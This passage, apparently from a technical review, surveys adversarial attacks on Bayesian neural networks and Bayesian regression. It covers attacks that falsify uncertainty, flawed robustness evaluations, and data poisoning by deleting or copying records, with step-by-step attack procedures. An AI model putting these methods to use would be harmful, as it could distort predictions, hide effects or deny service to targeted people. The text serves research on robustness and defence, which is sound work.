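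Lowering entropy is therefore not difficult in general. The MNIST attacks used the ℓ∞ budget of 0.3, which is much larger than the budget in the letter experiment, and a large enough change seems to overcome whatever made the letters resistant.

HMC resisted the attack better than the approximate methods did, though on both datasets it still did slightly worse than random rejection. Variational approximations tend to cover only one peak of the posterior, so this result fits the idea that diverse draws make false confidence harder to produce. But the attack estimated its gradient from ten draws per step, which represent a diverse posterior less well than a narrow one, so an attacker who used more draws might do better against HMC. Feng and colleagues also trained the HMC network on only 10,000 images to save memory, so its advantage may not come from better inference alone.

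### The same labels with the wrong confidence

An attacker can also distort a model's uncertainty estimates on ordinary inputs without changing any predicted labels. According to *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* (2024), the first attack designed to disrupt an uncertainty measure appeared in Galil and El-Yaniv's *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy* (2021). They imagine a lender that approves only the applicants its model is most confident will repay, and an attacker who wants it to lend to people who will default. The attacker can make the model's mistakes look more certain than its correct answers, which leaves accuracy unchanged. Reversing the model's predictions would lower its accuracy, which the lender might notice.

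Their method, Attack on Confidence Estimation (ACE), treats each input as follows:

1. Compute the gradient of the model's confidence with respect to the input.
2. If the predicted label is correct, take a step of size ε that lowers the confidence. If it is wrong, take a step that raises it.
3. If the step changes the label, halve ε and try again, up to 15 times. If no step works, leave the input alone.

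The changes can be very small because no input has to cross a decision boundary. The attack also does some damage as soon as one wrong answer moves above a correct one in the ranking.

Galil and El-Yaniv tested ACE on the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. In their black-box version, the attacker sees only the target's predicted labels and takes gradients from substitute networks, usually ten copies of a standard design called ResNet50. The table gives the average error rate among the retained predictions, over all possible shares of images to retain. If the confidence ranking were random, this average would equal the overall error rate. Pixel values run from 0 to 1:

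| Target | Random ranking | No attack | ε = 0.005 | ε = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 24.0% | 7.0% | 43.7% | 45.7% |
| EfficientNetB0 | 22.3% | 6.9% | 18.5% | 30.1% |
| MobileNetV2 | 28.2% | 9.0% | 23.7% | 31.8% |
| MobileNetV2 with Monte Carlo dropout | 28.2% | 9.5% | 21.3% | 27.5% |
| Ensemble of five ResNet50s | 22.4% | 6.4% | 27.9% | 38.1% |
| The same ensemble, substitutes of other designs | 22.4% | 6.4% | 18.2% | 29.1% |

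The attacks degraded ResNet50 most, probably because the substitutes had the same design. The ensemble was more resistant than a single ResNet50, and larger ensembles resisted white-box attacks better than smaller ones. Dropout also helped a little, but at the larger budget its confidence ranking was hardly better than random, so neither method preserved useful uncertainty.

An attacker with full knowledge of the model needs a smaller perturbation. At ε = 0.005, just over one step on the usual 256-level brightness scale, almost all of the 20% of answers that EfficientNetB0 was most confident in were wrong. The network gets about 22% of the images wrong overall, so the attack almost completely reversed its ranking of answers by confidence.

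Another target was SelectiveNet, a network that learns during training when to reject an input. The version built on VGG16, a standard network, accepts 77.8% of the CIFAR-10 test images and misclassifies 0.67% of those. The attack raised this error rate to 8.29%. ACE doesn't change the predicted labels, so the network still misclassifies 6.46% of all test images. If all of those were accepted, the error rate among accepted images would be 8.30%, which means the attack got nearly all of them past the rejection stage.

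Against Monte Carlo dropout, Galil and El-Yaniv did more damage at larger budgets by attacking the confidence of a single pass with dropout switched off than by directly attacking the uncertainty measure, the entropy of many passes. The single-pass attack doesn't need posterior draws. A defender who tests only attacks on the entropy may therefore overestimate the system's resistance.

ACE's main weakness is that the attacker needs to know which predictions are correct. Galil and El-Yaniv suggest using another accurate model's predictions in place of the true labels, or ignoring correctness and raising the confidence of every approval and lowering the confidence of every refusal. The attacks on letters and clothing avoid this problem because every answer about an unfamiliar image is wrong.

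Ledda and colleagues propose a "stabilizing" attack that also needs no labels. It finds the class that the averaged prediction favours and changes the input to make that class even more probable. This reduces uncertainty more thoroughly than minimising the variance between posterior draws, since draws that all give a 60/40 split have no variance but an entropy of 0.97 bits.

They found that attacks aimed only at uncertainty manipulate it more effectively than attacks that also try to change the label. Their account of an earlier attack suggests why. As a prediction moves from one class to another, the draws disagree and the variance rises. The variance falls only once the new class is dominant, so the attacker needs a larger change to the input.

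### Larger models and later attacks

The Bayesian experiments used small networks and simple images. The letter attack succeeded against a network of about 8,000 parameters, and the HMC network in the clothing experiment had about 100,000. In both, the attacker knew everything about the model. ACE worked on much larger networks with far less knowledge of the model, but those networks had no posterior over their weights beyond what dropout or an ensemble provides.

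Later evidence on larger models is also limited to standard attacks on labels. *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP* (2025) examines CLIP, which classifies images by matching them to text descriptions. PGD and two other strong white-box attacks, with a budget of only 1/255, lowered both accuracy and predictive entropy on most of 16 datasets. Because these attacks targeted the labels, the false confidence was a side effect of making the model wrong.

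A model that resists some attacks can still give unreliable uncertainty estimates. In their later work on a unified Bayesian framework, Arce and colleagues found that an MNIST classifier trained on attacked images seemed robust to standard attacks but performed poorly under an attack on entropy. *Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt, 2026) found that several training methods that improved accuracy under attack also made uncertainty a worse guide to which answers were wrong.

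Sournac and colleagues also use an attack on the strength of a network's evidence. Their network outputs a positive number for each class, and the class probabilities are these numbers divided by their sum. The attack distorts these outputs as much as the budget allows, whether or not the label changes. Outputs of 2 and 2 give the same even split as 200 and 200, but the second pair represents much more evidence. Entropy depends only on the probabilities, so a system that monitors entropy alone would miss a change from the first pair to the second.

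Sometimes the attacker is the model's owner. *Confidential Guardian* (2025) considers an owner who wants the model to be uncertain about a chosen group of inputs but still label them correctly, so that an accuracy audit finds nothing wrong. The paper proves that suitable network parameters always exist and gives a practical way to train them. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025), a thesis on selective prediction, describes how an owner could use such a model to deny service to particular people while appearing merely cautious.

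This attack doesn't change the query and need not change the training data. Proving that the owner ran the model correctly is not enough to expose it, because the false uncertainty is built into the parameters. An outsider with access to the training data could produce a related effect by poisoning it. Carreau and colleagues raised the uncertainty about a regression slope by deleting records with extreme inputs, and lowered it by duplicating them.

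## Whether averaging over a posterior protects a model by itself

The attacks described so far succeeded against models that average over a posterior. But several papers from 2018 to 2022 argued that this averaging should make a model robust without any added defence, and one reported a BNN that classified 97% of attacked digits correctly.

### Models that cannot have adversarial examples

Gal and Smith (2018), in *Sufficient Conditions for Idealised Models to Have No Adversarial Examples*, proved that a classifier has no adversarial examples if it meets two conditions. Its output must stay the same under every change to an input that preserves the true label, such as moving a digit a few pixels to the left. Its epistemic uncertainty must also be high at every input that is not close to a training example or to one changed in this way.

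The proof uses two classes and defines a prediction as confident if one class has a probability above 90%. The idealised model is certain of the correct label at every training example and every harmless variant. Its output changes continuously with the input, so each of these points has a ball around it in which the model stays confident and correct. Outside the balls, the condition on uncertainty requires mutual information above 0.47 bits, the entropy of a 90/10 split. Predictive entropy is never lower than mutual information, so the model can't be confident there. The model therefore never makes a confident wrong prediction.

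The condition on uncertainty comes close to assuming the result, and Gal and Smith stress that they do not prove that such a model exists. They also count only confident errors as adversarial examples, so the theorem doesn't rule out attacks that make a model uncertain about ordinary inputs. The condition on harmless changes keeps the theorem from being trivial, since a model could otherwise avoid confident errors by rejecting everything outside its training set. In their example, two concentric spheres have different labels, and a model that ignores rotations can learn the task from one point on each sphere. For photographs, it is very hard to say which changes the model should ignore.

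Gal and Smith tested the idea on artificial digits, using a BNN with HMC and a strong gradient attack. With a maximum change of 0.2, the attack changed 97% of an ordinary network's labels but only 32% of the BNN's. Random noise of the same size changed 3% and 23% respectively. They conclude that the attack failed against HMC because it did little better than noise. But the BNN was also far more sensitive to noise than the ordinary network. Each step of the attack used the gradient of a single network, newly drawn from the posterior, instead of the gradient of the averaged prediction, which probably made the attack weaker.

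### Why the averaged gradient can vanish

Carbone, Laurenti and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Gradient-Based Attacks*, proposed a more specific mechanism. It concerns the data manifold, the set of inputs that can actually occur, which usually has far fewer dimensions than the space of all possible inputs. Their argument has four steps:

1. A very wide network, trained to convergence on unlimited data, has zero loss everywhere on the data manifold.
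2. The loss is then constant along the manifold, so its gradient can only point straight off it.
3. For every such network, there is another that makes the same predictions on the manifold and has the opposite gradient off it, because no data constrain the network there.
4. With a flat prior, the two networks have the same posterior weight, so their gradients cancel in the average.

An attack that follows the averaged gradient then has no direction to move in, even though it could fool each network separately.

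The last step is weak because each network can have an opposite without the two groups having equal weight in the posterior. The follow-up paper, *On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks* (Bortolussi, Carbone and colleagues, 2022), therefore describes the earlier cancellation as a conjecture and proves it in a different way.

The new proof uses the fact that a BNN with independent normal priors on its weights becomes a Gaussian process as its width grows without limit. A Gaussian process is a distribution over functions, and its average prediction at x is a weighted sum of similarities K(x, x_i) between x and the training inputs. For the usual network designs, K depends only on dot products. If the data manifold is a linear subspace, such as a plane through the origin, a direction v perpendicular to it has a dot product of zero with x and with every x_i. A small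 step from x along v therefore changes neither the similarities nor the average prediction to first order. This holds for any number of training points. The proof needs unlimited data only to make the loss, and with it the gradient along the manifold, zero.

The linear regression shows the same effect if, as in the backdoor example, a third covariate is always 0 in the training data. The data then lie in a plane, and the posterior for the third coefficient is the same as its prior. The third coefficient is typically of size 1 in each posterior draw, but its average over draws is 0. An attacker who changes the third covariate therefore moves the predictions of individual draws without moving their mean. A regression fitted by gradient descent without a penalty would leave the third coefficient at its initial value, which the attacker could exploit.

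In this example, the average slope is 0 only because the prior mean is 0. Ridge regression would also set the third coefficient to 0, so in a linear model this protection does not require a posterior. The slopes along the plane are still −1 and 2, so every attack on the first two covariates works as before.

Bortolussi and colleagues confirmed the effect on a regression whose data lie on a line in a plane. With 512 hidden neurons, the average slope off the line was 0.013 for one of their HMC networks and 0.123 for an ordinary network. The slopes along the line were about 1.2 and 1.5, respectively.

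### Assumptions that fail in practice

Real images do not form a linear subspace. If they did, the average of any two digit images would be another plausible digit, but Smith and Gal's halfway blends looked like one digit laid over another. Bortolussi and colleagues reply that the cancellation may still hold approximately, because for many kernels only nearby training points affect a prediction, and a curved manifold is nearly flat over short distances. They do not say how flat the manifold must be for this approximation to hold.

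The other assumptions fail too:

- Networks have a finite width and make errors. The HMC networks in these experiments classified between 91% and 95% of clean MNIST digits correctly, so their loss was not zero on the data manifold.
- The posterior is approximate. Variational inference tends to produce draws that are too similar, and similar draws have similar gradients, which don't cancel.
- The result is a limit. Carbone and colleagues admit that they have no rigorous way to tell how close a given network is to it.

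Even if the averaged gradient is exactly zero at the original input, it says nothing about inputs a short distance away. Suppose that three posterior draws each give the correct class log-odds of 4, and that a change r in some direction off the data manifold adds 40r to the log-odds of one draw and subtracts 20r from those of the other two. The three slopes sum to zero. The probabilities of the correct class are:

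| Change r | First draw | Each of the other draws | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | 0.03% | 99.99% | 67% |
| 0 | 98.2% | 98.2% | 98.2% |
| 0.05 | 99.8% | 95.3% | 96.8% |
| 0.3 | 100% | 11.9% | 41% |

At r = 0 the average is flat, so a gradient attack that starts there doesn't move. But the model gives the wrong label at r = 0.3, and an attack that starts from a random point such as r = 0.05 has a usable gradient towards that error. A model with two classes and perfectly symmetric draws would keep its label in this case and only become less certain, but real networks aren't guaranteed to have this symmetry.

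### The experiments that seemed to confirm it

Carbone and colleagues measured the gradients of BNNs on 1,000 test images and found that they shrank towards zero as more posterior draws entered the average. Some shrinkage would occur in any case. If the gradients of 100 draws pointed in unrelated directions, averaging would make them about ten times smaller without any exact cancellation. Gradient attacks such as FGSM also use only the sign of each component, so a tiny gradient can be as useful as a large one. Carbone and colleagues recognised this, and attacked the networks directly. They used 500 images, an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1 and 250 posterior draws, and added a control that changed each pixel by 0.1 in a random direction. The table gives the accuracy that remained:

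| Network | Random noise | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, HMC | 85.0% | 96.0% | 97.0% |
| MNIST, variational inference | 95.6% | 93.6% | 93.8% |
| FashionMNIST, HMC | 81.2% | 84.8% | 82.6% |
| FashionMNIST, variational inference | 74.4% | 83.4% | 91.6% |

In three of the four cases, random noise did more damage than either gradient attack. Carbone and colleagues take this as confirmation that the gradients had become useless to an attacker. But the noisy images are within the attacker's budget, so the HMC network's accuracy on MNIST under the best possible attack is at most 85%, whatever PGD finds. A useful search should find attacks that do at least as much damage as noise. On FashionMNIST, 15 steps of PGD also did less damage to the variational network than the single step of FGSM, which is another reason to suspect that PGD was a weak attack here.

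The 2022 paper reports less striking figures at the same budget. PGD reduced accuracy on MNIST from 91.4% to 86.4% for HMC, from 97.4% to 50.8% for variational inference and from 98.4% to 33.4% for an ordinary network. The HMC network was still the most accurate under attack, although it was the least accurate of the three on clean images.

### Attacks that use no gradient

If BNNs were protected only because their gradients vanish, an attacker could look for errors in another way. Yuan, Wicker and Laurenti (2020), in *Gradient-Free Adversarial Attacks for Bayesian Neural Networks*, tried three methods. Their zeroth-order attack estimates the gradient from the outputs alone, by changing the input slightly and observing how the prediction changes. Their surrogate attack trains an ordinary network to imitate the BNN's predictive distribution on the training images, then runs a gradient attack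 on the imitation. The genetic attack does not estimate a gradient at all:

1. Draw a set of random changes within the budget and add each to the image.
2. Query the BNN on every altered image and score each change by the loss it causes.
3. Pick changes in random pairs and keep the higher-scoring one from each pair.
4. Combine the winners into new changes and randomly alter some of them.
5. Repeat from the scoring step for a fixed number of generations, then return the best change.

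With a budget of 0.1 on MNIST, PGD left the accuracy of HMC networks at about 95%, but the genetic attack fooled them on up to 40% of the images they still classified correctly under gradient attacks. On FashionMNIST, with a budget of 0.05, the genetic attack improved on PGD by up to 30%. PGD was often strong enough against networks with a cruder approximation of the posterior. For one kind, which approximates the posterior from the path of an ordinary training run, PGD reduced accuracy on MNIST to about 10%, the level of random guessing.

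The zeroth-order attack did no better than PGD against HMC networks, while the surrogate attack did considerably better. This makes sense if the averaged prediction is flat around the image, because estimating the slope from outputs gives the same answer as computing it directly. The result also weakens a later argument by Bortolussi and colleagues, who found that BNNs withstood a zeroth-order attack better than ordinary networks did and took this as a sign that the protection extends beyond gradient attacks. Yuan and colleagues had already found that a zeroth-order attack misses many of the errors a genetic search finds, so it was a poor choice for that test.

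Gal and Smith described another attack that uses no gradients. The attacker queries a dropout network on a grid over an autoencoder's compressed space and decodes the points that are far from any training image but where the network's uncertainty is low. This attack produces new images instead of small changes to existing ones, so a limit on the distance from an original image does not apply to it.

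Yuan and colleagues attribute the gap between the genetic attack and PGD to the uninformative gradients of BNNs. But their PGD took only five steps and followed an average of gradients, so the weakness of their PGD could also explain the gap.

### Errors in the published attacks

Feng and colleagues examined the code behind the robustness claims in four papers, including the two on vanishing gradients. (One of the four claimed that uncertainty could detect attacked images, which is a separate question.) They then attacked the MNIST networks again with corrected code:

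| Network | Attack | Reported accuracy | Accuracy after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | FGSM | 96.0% | 11.62% |
| HMC | PGD | 97.0% | 2.19% |
| Variational inference | FGSM | 93.6% | 51.45% |
| Variational inference | PGD | 93.8% | 0.07% |

Without an attack, accuracy was 95.9% for HMC and 97.4% for variational inference. The corrected PGD attack uses only gradients, so its success shows that these networks' gradients had not vanished enough to protect them.

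Feng and colleagues found three errors. One was a repeated softmax, the function that turns a network's scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by their sum. The BNN code already returned probabilities, but the standard loss function expects scores and applied softmax again. With ten classes, the second softmax gives the correct class a probability of 23% when the network is certain and right, and 8.5% when it is certain and wrong. The loss therefore stays between 1.46 and 2.46 instead of ranging from zero to infinity, and a completely wrong prediction adds only a little more loss than a correct one.

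Another error came from limited numerical precision. The networks produced very large scores, and the common 32-bit format rounds e⁻¹⁰⁴ to zero. If the leading class's score is more than 104 above the others, their probabilities become exactly zero, and so does the gradient. FGSM and PGD use the gradient's sign, which is then also zero, so they leave the image unchanged. Feng and colleagues divided the scores by 100 while computing the attack, then tested the resulting images on the original, unscaled network. The rescaling helped the attacker find the changes but did not make the network easier to fool.

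The remaining error is in the order of averaging. The attack averaged the gradients of the separate draws, which amounts to attacking their average loss, but the system's answer depends on the averaged prediction. Suppose two draws assign probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 to the true class. The averaged probability is 0.5, which gives a loss of −log 0.5 = 0.69, whereas the average of the two losses is (0.11 + 2.30)/2 = 1.20.

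An attacker who maximises the average loss can waste effort on draws that are already wrong:

| Attacker's change | Average loss | Averaged probability of the true class |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.20 | 0.50 |
| Second draw from 0.1 to 0.01 | 2.35 | 0.455 |
| First draw from 0.9 to 0.6 | 1.41 | 0.35 |

Lowering the second draw's probability raises the average loss more, but lowering the first draw's does more to fool the model. In terms of the scores, the second draw has nine times as much influence as the first on the gradient of the average loss, while the two have equal influence on the gradient of the averaged prediction's loss. This difference matters more when the draws disagree more, so the error favours models with a diverse posterior.

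These corrections do not account for the whole drop from 97.0% to 2.19%. Carbone and colleagues used a budget of 0.1, while the appendix to Feng and colleagues' paper gives 0.3 for the new attack. Part of the drop must come from allowing changes three times as large, but the published figures don't show how much.

Two other comparisons keep the budget fixed. A 2021 paper by Zhang and others proposed an extra term in the training loss to make BNNs more robust. Its attack took gradients from a single random draw, and its PGD used a step size of 10,000 or more, so every step jumped between extremes of the budget. With these errors corrected, accuracy on MNIST at a budget of 0.16 fell from 44.2% to 24.0% under FGSM, and from 11.4% to 4.2% under PGD. The second comparison involves a BNN trained to resist attacks, whose code also contained the repeated softmax and the averaged gradients. These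 errors alone can make a fragile network look fairly robust. Feng and colleagues say that they gave an HMC network an accuracy of 40% on FashionMNIST at a budget of 0.1, and that the correct figure would be about 6%.

### Bayesian and ordinary networks side by side

Feng and colleagues also trained their own networks and attacked ordinary ones in the same way. They used the same settings as in their clothing experiment, with a budget of 0.3 for MNIST and 0.1 for FashionMNIST, and all the networks in the table have the same small convolutional design:

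| Network | MNIST, FGSM | MNIST, PGD | FashionMNIST, FGSM | FashionMNIST, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 21.4% | 0.57% | 32.8% | 6.7% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 10.2% | 0.52% | 18.5% | 5.4% |
| Variational inference on weights | 2.6% | 0.64% | 14.0% | 5.5% |
| Variational inference on functions | 41.9% | 0.60% | 23.9% | 5.5% |
| Ordinary network | 37.2% | 1.10% | 34.7% | 8.0% |

Under PGD, every network did worse than random guessing, which would be right 10% of the time. The ordinary network was slightly more accurate than any of the Bayesian ones on both datasets, though the differences are too small to matter. On CIFAR-10 photographs, with a larger network and a budget of 8/255, accuracy under PGD was between 4.2% and 5.3% for the three approximate methods and 4.7% for the ordinary network.

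Results this close to zero can't show a modest advantage, because a large enough budget defeats any undefended network. Feng and colleagues therefore repeated the tests at smaller budgets and found no marked advantage for BNNs. Accuracy under attack at these budgets depended strongly on random seeds and on training settings such as the learning rate and the prior variance. A single pair of networks compared at a small budget, as in the earlier comparisons, could therefore easily differ for reasons unrelated to the posterior. Feng and colleagues also cite a 2021 thesis in which Blaas found no difference between an HMC network and an ordinary one on MNIST and FashionMNIST.

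The paper gives the HMC network's accuracy on clean digits as 99.3% in the results but about 96% in the appendix. Either figure is high enough for the theorem's supporters to expect some protection, but PGD reduced the network's accuracy to less than 1%.

### Testing a Bayesian model

Feng and colleagues turn the errors they found into advice for anyone who claims that a BNN is robust:

- Attack the loss of the averaged prediction.
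- Check whether the model returns scores or probabilities, and apply softmax only once.
- Freeze the normalisation layers, but leave random components such as dropout switched on.
- Watch the gradients throughout the attack. If they reach zero, the attack has a numerical problem.
- Increase the budget until the model fails. If it doesn't, attack an ordinary network with parameters from the posterior, or a few fixed draws.
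- If PGD fails, try AutoAttack, a standard collection of stronger attacks.
- Attack every output that the system relies on, including its uncertainty.

Increasing the budget is a simple way to check an attack. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5 lets an attacker turn any image into the same uniform grey, so no classifier can do better than guessing. If accuracy stays well above chance at that budget, the attack is faulty. Comparing the attack with random noise is just as simple, and the results of Carbone and colleagues would have failed this test, since noise beat PGD on three of their four networks.

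### What is left of the argument

Feng and colleagues do not dispute the theorem. They criticize the experiments of Carbone and colleagues, and say that the theory does not seem to explain how these networks behave. The experiment with data on a line shows that the cancellation does occur in the setting of the proof, but the claim that it protects image classifiers of practical size has lost most of its support.

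Some of the original evidence is ambiguous. Carbone and colleagues trained more than 1,000 networks and found that the more accurate HMC networks were also more robust to FGSM, whereas ordinary networks became less robust as they became more accurate. This fits the theorem, since accurate networks are closer to zero loss. But accurate networks may also produce larger scores, in which case the numerical error would make the attack fail more often. Repeating the experiment with corrected attacks could distinguish between the two explanations.

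A more accurate posterior may still help protect uncertainty estimates, since HMC resisted attacks on them better than the approximate methods. But it does not guarantee safety, even in a small model, as the attack on the winery's network showed.

Feng and colleagues leave open whether larger HMC networks are robust, because training them takes supercomputer-scale hardware. Wider networks would be closer to the limit in the theorem, but natural images would still not lie on a linear subspace.

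## How poisoned training data moves the posterior

The evasion attacks described so far left the posterior unchanged. Poisoning changes it, and the effect is easiest to see when a statistician estimates an average. Suppose there are 20 measurements with a mean of 1.0, the largest of which is 3.0, and the noise variance is 1. With a flat prior, the posterior for the true average is normal. Its mean is the average of the recorded measurements, and its variance is 1 divided by their number. Someone who can delete and copy records, but not edit them, could do the following:

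| Attacker's change | Records | Posterior mean | Posterior standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 1.000 | 0.224 |
| Delete the largest measurement | 19 | 0.895 | 0.229 |
| Duplicate the largest measurement | 21 | 1.095 | 0.218 |
| Add 20 copies of it | 40 | 2.000 | 0.158 |

A single deletion or duplication moves the posterior mean by a little under half a standard deviation. Duplication also narrows the posterior without any new evidence, because the model treats every record as an independent measurement. With 20 copies, the posterior mean is more than six of the new standard deviations from 1.0, the estimate from the unpoisoned data.

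Deleting a measurement x_i changes the mean by (1 − x_i)/19, so deleting a measurement of 1.0 would not change it. An attacker who can only delete and copy records can therefore move the mean only if the honest measurements differ from one another.

### Searching for the best weights

To lower an average, the attacker only needs to delete the largest measurements. Moving one regression coefficient without changing the others is harder, because each record affects all of them. There are also about 5 × 10²⁰ ways to delete 20 records out of 100.

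Carreau and colleagues search over the whole-number record weights w_i introduced earlier, within the budget B and the cap L on any one weight. The attacker minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(π_A‖π_w) from a target distribution π_A over the parameters to the poisoned posterior π_w. Let f_i(γ) be the log-likelihood of record i and Z(w) the normalising constant of the poisoned posterior. Without the terms that don't depend on w, the objective is

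F(w) = log Z(w) − Σᵢ w_i E_A[f_i]

Z(w) is hard to compute, but the derivative of its logarithm with respect to w_i is just the average of f_i under the poisoned posterior. The gradient is therefore a difference between two expected log-likelihoods:

∂F/∂w_i = E_w[f_i] − E_A[f_i]

If a record fits the current posterior better than it fits the target, its gradient is positive and the attacker lowers its weight. In the example, suppose the target has a mean of 0.8 and the original variance. The gradient for a measurement x_i is 0.2(x_i − 0.9), which is 0.42 for the measurement of 3.0 and −0.28 for one of −0.5. The attacker therefore deletes the measurement of 3.0 and copies the one of −0.5.

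If the weights could be fractions, the problem would be convex, so a search could not get stuck in a local minimum that isn't the best one. This is because the second derivatives of F are the covariances of the log-likelihoods under the poisoned posterior, and a covariance matrix has no negative eigenvalues. Carreau and colleagues therefore solve the fractional problem first:

1. Draw parameter values from the current poisoned posterior and from the target.
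2. Average the log-likelihood of each record over both sets of draws and subtract, which gives the gradient.
3. Move the weights against the gradient and project them back within the limits.
4. Repeat until the expected improvement is negligible.
5. Round the weights to the nearest whole numbers that respect the budget.

For example, three weights of 0.4 would all round to 0, but with a budget of 2 the attacker can delete only two of those records, so the third keeps its weight of 1.

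The paper's main convergence proof assumes that the covariance matrix has no eigenvalues near zero. This assumption fails in the example, where the 20 log-likelihoods are all combinations of γ and γ² plus a constant, so the matrix has rank 2. Other step-size rules don't need the assumption. The low rank also helps the attacker. Any two sets of weights with the same total and the same weighted sum of measurements produce the same posterior, so the attacker can pick the less conspicuous one.

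Rounding can make a good fractional solution worse, so Carreau and colleagues also tried a greedy search that changes one weight by 1, re-estimates the gradient and repeats. Their baseline, adapted from the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), estimates the gradient once and changes the B records with the largest gradient entries.

### How many records it takes

The first test used 100 simulated observations with a true slope of 0.3. The attacker wanted to move the posterior mean of the slope to zero and leave the rest of the posterior unchanged. With 20 changes, the poisoned posterior overlapped substantially with the target, and with 30, their means were almost identical. The clean posterior had a standard deviation of about 0.05, so the attack moved the mean by about six standard deviations. FGSM pushed the slope further past zero as the budget grew. Above 40 changes, two of the relax-and-round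 searches also got worse, because rounding altered more of their weights.

In further simulations with a budget of 10, the attack had almost no effect on data with little noise, but it reduced the slope to about 0.05 when the noise standard deviation was 1. Carreau and colleagues attribute the larger effect on noisy data to outliers. In a linear regression, however, both the effect of deleting a record and the posterior standard deviation grow in proportion to the noise. More noise therefore puts the original slope fewer posterior standard deviations from zero, without letting the attacker move it by many more.

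In a dataset of 404 Boston house prices, the attacker tried to hide the effect of the number of rooms on price. Thirty changes, or 7% of the data, lowered the posterior mean of the rooms coefficient from 3.2 to 0.8, and 50 changes concentrated the posterior near zero. The attack deleted records of expensive houses with many rooms and cheap houses with few. It hardly changed the coefficient for a house's age, so someone who checked the other results would have noticed little wrong.

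An attack on data from a microcredit trial in Mexico needed far fewer changes. The data covered 16,560 businesses, some with access to loans and some without, and the model estimated the effect of access on profit, assuming normal noise. On the clean data, the posterior mean was −4.71 and the 95% interval included zero. After 20 changes, 0.12% of the data, the mean was 6.28 and the interval ran from 0.02 to 12.43, so a policymaker might have concluded that the loans raised profits.

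The attack on the trial moved the estimate by less than two of its original standard deviations, which explains part of the difference. The rest comes from a few extreme profits. If profits had followed the normal distribution the model assumes, the 20 records most useful to the attacker could have moved the estimate by only about half a standard deviation. The target also affected which records the search deleted. When limited to one change and given a modest target, the search kept the most extreme record, because deleting it would have changed the estimated noise level too much. With a more extreme target, the search deleted that record.

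The last dataset consists of 979 text messages, about half of them spam. In a logistic regression, the word "your" had a coefficient of 1.01, making it evidence of spam, and the attacker wanted to make that coefficient negative. One search, allowed 15 changes, deleted 8 of the 161 spam messages that contained the word and duplicated 2 of the 30 legitimate ones. With 25 changes, the cruder FGSM attack made the coefficient negative with a probability above 90%. The more careful searches never reached that probability because they also had to preserve the other 47 word coefficients.

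### Targeting a few averages or a decision

An attacker who cares only about the word "your" gains nothing by preserving the other coefficients. Naveiro and colleagues therefore replace the Kullback–Leibler divergence with the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). This measure compares the averages of many functions under two distributions and takes the largest difference. If the attacker restricts it to combinations of a few chosen functions h_j, the squared discrepancy becomes

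MMD² = Σⱼ (E_w[h_j] − E_A[h_j])²

The gradient for record i is twice a sum over j, where each term is the remaining error in the jth average times the posterior covariance between h_j and f_i. This covariance measures the record's influence on that average. In the example with 20 measurements, the covariance between the true average and the log-likelihood of the largest measurement is 0.1, so deleting that measurement should lower the mean by about 0.1 and duplicating it should raise the mean by about 0.1. The exact changes are 0.105 and 0.095.

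An attack with a narrower target generally has a non-convex objective, so the search may end at a local optimum. It can also cause side effects. Naveiro and colleagues simulated 200 records with two correlated covariates and tried to move the first coefficient from 2 to 0. With 100 changes, the attack on that coefficient alone succeeded, but the second coefficient moved from about −0.8 to 0.7. A version that targeted the full posterior moved the first coefficient only to 0.5 and kept the second near −0.6. When covariates rise and fall together, the data constrain the coefficients' combined effect more than each coefficient separately, so an attacker can more easily lower one by raising the other.

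The next experiment used 152 soil samples from the banks of the river Meuse and allowed only deletions. The clean analysis linked frequent flooding to higher zinc levels, with a coefficient of 0.42 and a 95% interval from 0.18 to 0.66. Deleting 20 sites reduced the coefficient to 0.05, with an interval from −0.21 to 0.30. A simpler attack deleted the 20 sites that individually gave the most support to a flooding effect, but the interval stayed above zero, from 0.05 to 0.48. Only eight sites were on both lists, so a defender who checked only the sites with the most individual support would have missed 12 of the first attack's 20 deletions.

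An attacker who wants to change a decision targets the difference in expected utility between two actions. Naveiro and colleagues illustrate this with radon measurements from 919 homes in the 85 counties of Minnesota. A regulator must decide whether a new home in Lake County needs treatment that costs 2,000. Under the clean posterior, the expected health cost of leaving the home untreated is about 2,188, so the regulator orders treatment. The attacker, perhaps a developer, can delete data only from homes in other counties.

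Six deletions left the expected health cost almost exactly at the threshold, and seven lowered it to 1,976 and reversed the decision. The deleted homes affected the prediction for Lake County because the hierarchical model estimates each county's radon level partly from the other counties. Most of the reduction came from a lower predicted level for the county. The rest came from a lower estimate of the noise. Health costs grow exponentially with the logarithm of the radon level, so a narrower distribution has a lower expected cost.

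Naveiro and colleagues chose Lake County because its decision was already close. The expected cost on the clean data was only 9% above the threshold, so seven deletions out of 919 were enough to change the decision. In a county with a clearer case for treatment, the attacker would have needed more deletions.

### Widening the posterior while holding its mean

The same method can make an analysis look inconclusive. Using the 200 simulated records, Naveiro and colleagues tried to raise the variance of the first coefficient to 0.5 while keeping its mean unchanged. The best searches raised the variance from 0.014 to between 0.22 and 0.28 and kept the mean within about 0.15 of its clean value. A shift of 0.15 is slightly more than one original standard deviation but less than a third of the new one.

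The budget was again 100 changes, half the number of records. Deleting 100 records at random would only have doubled the variance, so most of the increase came from the choice of records. But few attackers could make changes on this scale unnoticed.

How the attacker specifies the target also matters. In the experiment, the successful attack targeted the average squared distance from the clean mean. Targeting the average of the squared coefficient, though a natural choice, failed because this average rises whenever the mean moves away from zero. A shift of just 0.11 in the mean reduced the objective by 94% without widening the posterior, and the search then stalled.

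Carreau and colleagues had changed uncertainty on a smaller scale. In their simulation with 100 records, 25 changes doubled the standard deviation of the slope. An attack meant to reduce the standard deviation made 35 or more changes but lowered it by only about a quarter, and it also moved the mean.

### Editing the values

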